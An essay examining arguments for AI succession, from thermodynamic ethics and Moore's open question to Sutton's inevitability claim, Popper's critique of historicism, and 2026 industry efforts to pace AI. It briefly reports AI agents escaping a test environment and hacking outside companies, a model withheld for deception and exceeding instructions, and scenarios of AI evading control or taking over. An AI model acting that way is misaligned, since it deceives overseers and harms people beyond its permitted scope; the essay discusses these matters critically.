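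Efficiency is useful output divided by total input. Physics can measure the input, but it doesn't determine what counts as useful. For example, three members of a string quartet use a quarter less energy than all four, but they can't play the piece. Stewart, in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, argues that Weber's dismissal of Ostwald led sociologists to neglect Ostwald's important ideas about how societies depend on energy. She may well be right, but the value of his sociology doesn't justify his imperative.

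Around 1960 the American physicist Robert Bruce Lindsay proposed a "thermodynamic imperative". He argued that because order tends to turn into disorder under the second law, people should spend their lives creating as much order around them as they can. This rule is more appealing than Ostwald's, and it fits much of what people admire, such as building, writing and teaching. But more order is not always better. A prison can be more orderly than a playground, and a pond becomes more orderly when it freezes solid, which kills its fish.

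The table compares these rules with Verdon's.

| Author | Tendency in nature | Rule of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer | Matter becomes more varied and organised | Promote life, as long as it is pleasant |
| Ostwald | Free energy runs down | Don't waste it |
| Lindsay | Order turns into disorder | Resist by creating order |
| Verdon | Matter adapts to turn more free energy into entropy | Help the process to accelerate |

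Ostwald, Lindsay and Verdon all start from the second law, but they disagree about what people should do. Lindsay tells people to resist the tendency he describes, while Verdon tells them to speed up the one he describes. A follower of Lindsay would still increase total entropy, as a refrigerator does. But they would want the refrigerator to produce as little waste heat as possible, whereas someone who wanted to maximise entropy production would want it to produce as much as possible.

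### Can facts about nature settle what is good?

Many philosophers reject a strict gap between facts and values, so a successionist can fairly say that Hume and Moore have not settled the matter. In 1964 John Searle offered a derivation of an "ought" from an "is". If Jones says to Smith, "I promise to pay you five dollars," then Jones has made a promise, has placed himself under an obligation, and so ought to pay. Critics answer that Searle assumes, without saying so, that people ought to keep promises. But even if Searle is right, the obligation comes from something Jones did within a human practice, and people have made no such promise to advance a natural process.

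Other philosophers think that goodness is a natural property even though "good" has a meaning of its own. They compare it to water. The word "water" doesn't mean H<sub>2</sub>O, and people used it for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Researchers might similarly discover what goodness is. In that case, Moore's question would have felt open only because people didn't know the answer yet. This is the best reply to Moore, because it explains why his test could give the wrong result.

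The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out some replies to the comparison between "good" and "water". "Water" refers to whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which turned out to be H<sub>2</sub>O. It is unclear that "good" works in a similar way. If it did, people on two planets where different properties filled that role would mean different things by "good", and would talk past each other when they argued about ethics. Yet they seem to have a real disagreement. Philosophers have not reached a consensus on any of this. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential defences of Moore now focus on the role of ethical ideas in deciding what to do. Even a person who knew every natural property of AI succession would still have to decide whether to help it along.

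Even if the naturalists are right, they still have to find out which natural property goodness is, and their leading proposals don't favour a thermodynamic one. Richard Boyd, for example, suggested in 1988 that goodness consists of a group of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, health and freedom. Human extinction would be very bad on this view. A broader version could include the needs of AI systems, but it would count them alongside human needs.

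Philippa Foot's theory in *Natural Goodness* (2001) comes closer than most modern theories to an ethics of following nature. For Foot, an oak is a good oak if it has deep, strong roots, and a wolf that eats with the pack but won't hunt with it is a defective wolf. She argued that human goodness is likewise judged by a standard that comes from the way humans live. Each species has its own standard, so an AI's excellence as an AI gives humans no reason to make room for it. Foot's theory may support AI succession less than any other theory that bases ethics on nature.

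The Spectator's point about the origin of morality also supports a stronger argument. Human attachment to human survival is a product of natural selection, which would have favoured it whether or not it was justified. A successionist can therefore ask why anyone should trust that attachment. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral knowledge* that evolutionary theorists can now challenge morality in this way without defining "good" in natural terms or inferring an "ought" from an "is". The challenge therefore avoids both Moore's objection and Hume's.

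The argument is serious, but it applies equally to successionists' values. Natural selection also shaped human curiosity, ambition and admiration for clever people. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish that humanity should survive, it also discredits the wish that intelligence should spread to the stars. People can also keep a desire and reject the purpose that explains its origin. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception are doing nothing wrong.

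### Successionists who rely on value

Dan Faggella and Derek Shiller avoid most of these problems because they begin with a claim about what is valuable. In his essays, Faggella's two main requirements for a worthy successor to humanity are that it be conscious and that it be able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He uses Spinoza's Latin word *potentia* for the whole range of powers by which living things persist.

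According to Vox, he told the audience at his New York symposium that they could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". The strongest argument for his view is an analogy with evolution. If fish had been able to stop evolution 400 million years ago to keep the world for fish, there would have been no friendship, music or science, and the fish could not have imagined what they were preventing. Similarly, a world in which humans stay in charge forever may lack goods as far beyond their understanding as music is beyond a fish's.

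This argument gives people a real reason to let new kinds of mind develop. But the goods that came later didn't require fish to go extinct, and fish still make up about half of all vertebrate species. The argument also relies on looking back from a result that we like. Fish might judge that result differently, since it includes industrial trawling.

The word "cosmic" may also make the case seem stronger than it is. Mill warned that people easily confuse awe at vast size and power with moral admiration. He wrote that those who do so "may be aesthetically developed, but they are morally uncultivated". A mind the size of a galaxy would inspire awe, but people would still have to judge whether it was kind.

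Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) relies less on grandeur. He argues that people have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice, and that replacing humanity with artificial creatures that have better lives could be one way. To take an invented example, suppose the Earth's resources can support either 10 billion humans with lives worth 50 units each or 10 billion artificial creatures with lives worth 80 each. The second world contains 300 billion more units of well-being. If humans die out only because they stop having children, nobody dies early, and people alive now may seem to sacrifice little.

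The artificial creatures might not have any experiences, in which case the second world is worth nothing on this account. With the same figures, replacement has the higher expected value only if the creatures are more than 62.5 per cent (50/80) likely to be conscious. Even then, it would make sense to wait for better evidence, because extinction is irreversible.

A second weak point is the assumption that humans and artificial creatures must compete for the same resources. Artificial creatures that collected sunlight in space could leave the Earth to humans and lose almost nothing. Someone who wanted as much well-being as possible might still object to leaving it, although replacing humanity would add almost nothing to the total and would require people to give up everything they hope to pass on.

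### Value to whom?

Sigal Samuel, who reported on the symposium for Vox, objects to judging humanity from a cosmic point of view. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Samuel accepts that humans may keep changing themselves, as they always have (farming even reshaped their jaws), but says the task is to decide which changes to want.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe would be better off with a different species in charge, because the universe has no interests. It is less clear that it answers Shiller, whose artificial creatures would have good lives that are valuable to them. Relying on "valuable to us" alone is also risky, since slaveholders could have said the same about the society they defended.

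Someone defending a more careful version of Samuel's view could reply to Shiller that if something is good only when it is good for someone, beings who never exist lose nothing, and nobody wrongs them by not creating them. Replacing humanity, however, would harm people who exist now and want their families and cultures to continue. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. Its best-known difficulty is that almost any large policy changes who is born later. If a society used up its resources, its descendants would be different people from those who would otherwise have lived, so it could claim to have harmed none of them. Most people think it would still have done something wrong. Shiller's argument and the person-affecting view both have difficulties, and choosing between them is a question for population ethics.

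Laine criticises successionism for turning particular attachments into abstractions. He imagines a "forest successionist" who asks someone what is so good about the forest they love and, for each answer, offers plastic plants with more of that quality. Laine thinks no list of qualities captures everything that people love about a forest. He has the same worry about happiness, love and meaning. If someone maximised our definitions of them, we might find that the definitions had left out what mattered.

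Several readers replied that the comparison was unfair. One said that plastic plants obviously make a worse forest, and described a much better one, with trees the size of redwoods, fruit and nuts, high walkways and no mosquitoes. The reader added that people have already changed most American forests, and that 96 per cent of the old redwood forest on the West Coast has been logged, so there seems little reason to insist on the forest that happens to exist now. The reply is strong because it shows that Laine's example depends on imagining a poor substitute. But the same reader wouldn't want the new forest to replace every forest on Earth, since variety is valuable too, and this supports adding something new while keeping much of the old.

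Laine also argues that people may have goals and defend their place in the world without proving that this is best. The same reader objected that AI developers could say the same, and that AIs could use this right to claim the whole universe. The objection would be correct if the right had no limits, but ordinary rights do. A family may keep its home without showing that it makes the best use of the land, but this doesn't entitle it to take the rest of the street.

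Another reader felt no closer to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and saw no reason to call one group "us" and the other "them". A third defended Faggella, saying that the important question is what kind of process should shape the future, and that keeping humans in control could cause immense suffering if AI systems can suffer. The concern about suffering is the more serious of these two arguments, and people who reject successionism need to answer it. It supports protecting AI systems that can suffer, and perhaps limiting human power over them. It would support replacing humans only if someone showed that humans could never be trusted to respect those limits.

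These disagreements would remain whether physicists proved or refuted dissipative adaptation. Shiller would still think that people should create the beings with the best lives, and Laine would still object that well-being on paper can leave out what people love. If physicists discovered that intelligence tends to die out wherever it appears, someone who values it as Faggella does would have more reason to protect it, much as Lindsay wanted people to create order because disorder tends to win. Verdon could also make his argument without the physics if he defended the claim that more intelligence is better. Without some such value, even a complete theory of how matter becomes intelligent would not show that people are wrong to prefer their own children to AI successors.

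## Does inevitability give a reason to accept or hasten replacement?

A successionist could argue that AI succession is inevitable without claiming that it is good. Resistance would then waste effort, and people might as well accept succession or even hasten it. Whether this follows depends on what "inevitable" means.

### Necessary, likely, or hard to agree on

Some outcomes are physically necessary. The Sun, for example, will run out of hydrogen in its core in about 5 billion years, whatever anyone on Earth decides. The second law of thermodynamics allows complexity to grow but does not require it, so it does not support Verdon's claim that the law makes progress inevitable in the same way.

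Some outcomes are very likely but not inevitable. Suppose that AI systems have a 1 per cent chance of taking over from humans in any given year. The chance that they do so within 500 years is then more than 99 per cent. That figure depends on the yearly risk staying at 1 per cent. If people reduced the risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance over 500 years would fall to 39 per cent.

People also call an outcome inevitable when they could prevent it together but fail to cooperate. For example, two AI companies, A and B, might both prefer a slower race. The table shows how good each result is for A, in points.

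| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI industry. Suppose a government fines any company that races 2 points. Racing now gives A 2 points if B slows down and −1 if B races, so A does better by slowing down in both cases. The fine changes the outcome without changing physics or AI.

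### Sutton's four steps

Sutton's case for inevitability, which he set out in his 2025 interview with Patel, has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide on behalf of all humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level AI, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

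Sutton concluded that succession is "sort of inevitable", though he accepted that it could turn out well or badly. His argument describes a failure to coordinate, and he doesn't mention energy or entropy in any of its steps. Every step would stand if physicists refuted dissipative adaptation, but an effective treaty could undermine the argument.

His first step is true today, but governments can agree about one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Under a 1987 treaty, they phased out nearly all production of the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. AI is a harder case in some ways, because industry found affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. But training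 the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so only a few companies and governments would have to agree at first.

The second step is strong, and the argument may not need it. Companies already build very capable systems without fully understanding how they work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". AI could overtake people at everything else before anyone has a good theory of intelligence.

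AI doesn't seem to be limited to human ability either. Patel gave the example of AlphaGo, which could beat any human at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton's third step is therefore plausible as a claim about what is possible. But "we won't stop" is a forecast of what people will decide, so it depends on the first step.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. In its favour, humans have far more control over the world than chimpanzees do, and more resources help with almost any goal. Yet the cleverest people seldom run countries. A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance may be much more intelligent than the child, but is legally required to act in the child's interests, and the courts have the power to enforce this. AI systems might likewise remain under human authority for as long as people kept institutions that could overrule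 them. The fourth step becomes much more likely if people hand those institutions over to AI too, or if competition selects for AI systems that evade control.

Sutton told Patel that all four steps are "clear and sure to happen". But even if each step had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent. That would be a good reason to take succession seriously, but it is far from certainty.

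### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, the belief that history develops according to fixed laws towards a definite end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought historicists misunderstood how science makes predictions. A scientific law normally supports a conditional prediction, that if X happens, Y will follow. To predict Y without conditions, a scientist also has to know that X will happen. Astronomers can predict eclipses without conditions because the solar system, unlike human societies, is well isolated, changes little and repeats its motions.

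Popper also objected that people mistake trends for laws. In a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, he says that a trend's "persistence depends on the persistence of certain specific initial conditions". In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he said a trend such as population growth could continue for centuries and then change within a decade. World population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

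AI progress likewise depends on investment, chips, electricity and government permission. Unlike an eclipse forecast, a forecast of AI progress can affect the outcome, because investors and politicians read it and may change these conditions in response.

Popper's objection does not show that the trend in AI will end, and competition might keep it going for decades. A successionist could answer him by identifying the conditions that sustain the trend and showing that they will last. Sutton's first step identifies one such condition, disagreement among governments, but he gives no reason to think that they will always fail to agree about AI.

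Popper also objected on moral grounds. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he criticised "moral futurism", the view that the side that is going to win must be right, as a version of "might is right" that appeals to future might. Whether to support the winning side is a moral decision, and no forecast can settle it. Hume's point that "is" does not imply "ought" applies to "will be" as well. Expecting Germany to win the war in 1940 gave a Dane reason to prepare for a long occupation, but not to think the occupiers were right.

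According to Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025), Popper also feared that historicism encourages leaders to see themselves as "facilitators of an inescapable destiny" and to excuse any amount of suffering today for the sake of a glorious future. Hitler's takeover of Austria, where Popper was born, prompted his decision in 1938 to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Sutton is clearly not a totalitarian and asks only for acceptance, but someone who thought AI succession was both certain and glorious would have an excuse for ignoring the people who objected.

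### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed a more general reason for giving up, known as the idle argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate* (44 BC). According to the argument, fate has decided whether you will recover from an illness, and the outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He answered that some events are fated together. For example, it can't be fated that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. Similarly, it may be fated both that you will call a doctor and that you will recover as a result. Even if you are certain to recover, it doesn't follow that you would have recovered without the doctor.

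Even if AI succession is going to happen, it may happen because thousands of engineers work towards it and most other people do nothing. Its certainty would not show that it would happen whatever people did. Likewise, if humans are going to stay in charge, this may be because enough people worried about losing control and did something about it. Effort is pointless only when the outcome does not depend on human decisions, as with the death of the Sun. AI succession does depend on them, at least until AI systems can build their own successors without human help.

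### If help matters, so does resistance

Verdon says that progress is inevitable, but he also asks people to help accelerate it. If nothing people do can affect the outcome, his supporters' work achieves nothing. If their work instead raises the probability of AI succession from, say, 90 to 95 per cent, that increase is a reason for people who want succession to join the movement and for people who don't to oppose it.

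Accelerationists could reply that pushing a technology forward is easier than holding it back, because one developer can go ahead alone while restraint requires everyone. If each of ten developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten will is only about 11 per cent. This advantage is real, but it depends on the rules. A law that raised each developer's chance of holding back to 99 per cent would raise the chance that all ten do so to about 90 per cent.

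They could also say that the outcome is fixed but the timing is not. Karl Marx took this view of the transition from capitalism to socialism, writing that a society can only "shorten and lessen its birth-pangs" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*). Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil take a similar view of AI. This makes the position consistent, since people can hasten succession even if it would happen without their help. But if people can bring it forward by ten years, they can presumably also delay it, and many would value another decade of human government in which to find out whether AI systems are conscious.

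Delay also does harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay of even one year could lead to many deaths. That is a strong reason to speed up medical research with AI, but replacing the people this research is meant to save would defeat its purpose.

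### Preparing for what cannot be avoided

If something is inevitable, people should prepare for it. Everyone dies, for example, which is a good reason to write a will but no reason to die sooner. If AI systems are likely to become much more capable than people, it makes sense to decide now what powers they may have, who is responsible for the harm they do, and how to protect any that can suffer. People may be able to influence these arrangements even if they can't stop the change.

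Sutton told Patel that if there is to be change, it should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This condition is reasonable, but it conflicts with his claim that AI succession is inevitable, because people can volunteer only for something they can refuse. If most people refused, Sutton would have to give up either the condition or the claim.

He also said it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, since people who want different futures will clash. That is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to control the distant future, but it applies at least as much to people who would hasten human replacement, because they would be deciding the future for everyone else.

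Sutton is open to change because he thinks humanity has a poor record. Patel replied that Russians in the early 1900s also had good reason to want change, but that he would have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolshevik Revolution would bring before supporting it.

### How far people chose the pace of AI in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatories within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the signatories did not ask for a pause and that they disagree among themselves. They explained that every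 company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. They evidently thought the right tools could change the outcome, but they said those tools did not exist yet.

Companies can sometimes slow down without such tools. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

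In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned launch. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Competition did not force OpenAI to release it. But OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026) calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision kept one unsafe model from customers and delayed OpenAI by perhaps a month.

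Amodei's November essay is the clearest statement by a leading developer that the risks of AI depend on choices. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

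After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company is therefore willing to wait alone for less than a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. We would expect this if competition has a large influence on the pace of AI development.

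Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development. He gives three reasons, none of which is about a direction in nature: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Competition with China may be the hardest part of the problem, since neither government can easily check on the other. In September Amodei proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones anyway, while keeping export controls in place.

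Dave Karpf agrees that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but doubts that AI companies should police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. He thinks that profit steers technology and that regulation can change what is profitable, much as the fine does in the example of the two companies.

Some of the people building AI are already resigned to losing control of it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, describes talking to a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected a superintelligent AI to take control of humanity permanently. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but that "we cannot stop" superintelligence now, and that he was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo found this way of thinking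 was not unusual in the city, though few people welcomed human extinction.

One anonymous engineer and three weeks of conversations are limited evidence of what AI workers believe, and Teslo warns that people close to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society. But engineers who are resigned to superintelligence could help bring it about. If every engineer who fears it concludes that nobody can stop it and keeps building it, nobody will stop it. This reasoning is a case of the idle argument, so Chrysippus's reply applies to it.

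Others in the industry still treat human control as a choice. After Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions from humans, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, answered that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Companies' choices in 2026 delayed particular models by weeks or months and affected how the companies tested and released them. No government or group of companies showed that it could slow the whole field, so the first step of Sutton's argument still held at the end of the year. But the same companies' requests for rules suggest that the lack of agreement is a political problem, and some of the people best placed to judge think it is worth trying to solve.

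### Why the idea is comforting

Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionist ideas spread because they relieve mental conflict. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, and an idea that removes it can spread whether or not it is true.

Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and the habit of assuming that new technology makes life better. Successionism can ease all of these tensions. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the builder is a hero, obsolescence is an achievement, and the winning side is also the right one. Believing that succession is inevitable helps further, because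 builders can't be blamed for something they couldn't have prevented.

The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to test it. He notes that people can relieve the same discomfort in other ways, such as by believing that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. So comfort alone doesn't explain why someone would choose successionism over these more popular beliefs.

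Explaining why people believe in successionism also would not show that it is false. A patient who believes that a lump is harmless because the alternative is too frightening may still be right, and it takes a biopsy to find out. Kulveit says that he is explaining why these ideas spread, not testing whether they are true, although he thinks they are false and dangerous. A similar explanation could apply to his own side, since it can be flattering to believe that one is among the few who see a disaster coming.

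Such an explanation can weaken the evidence from other people's beliefs. Suppose that 60 per cent of AI engineers would call succession inevitable if it were, and that 50 per cent would say so even if it weren't, because the idea is comforting. Someone who thought inevitability 50 per cent likely, and then heard one engineer assert it, should raise that estimate only to about 55 per cent. Any reasons the engineer gave would still need an answer.

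Kulveit explains why the ideas spread and gives his own answers separately in an appendix. One answer is that a much wiser humanity might someday decide, after careful thought, to hand over to AI. He thinks that would be very different from a handover caused by competitors who could not stop racing.
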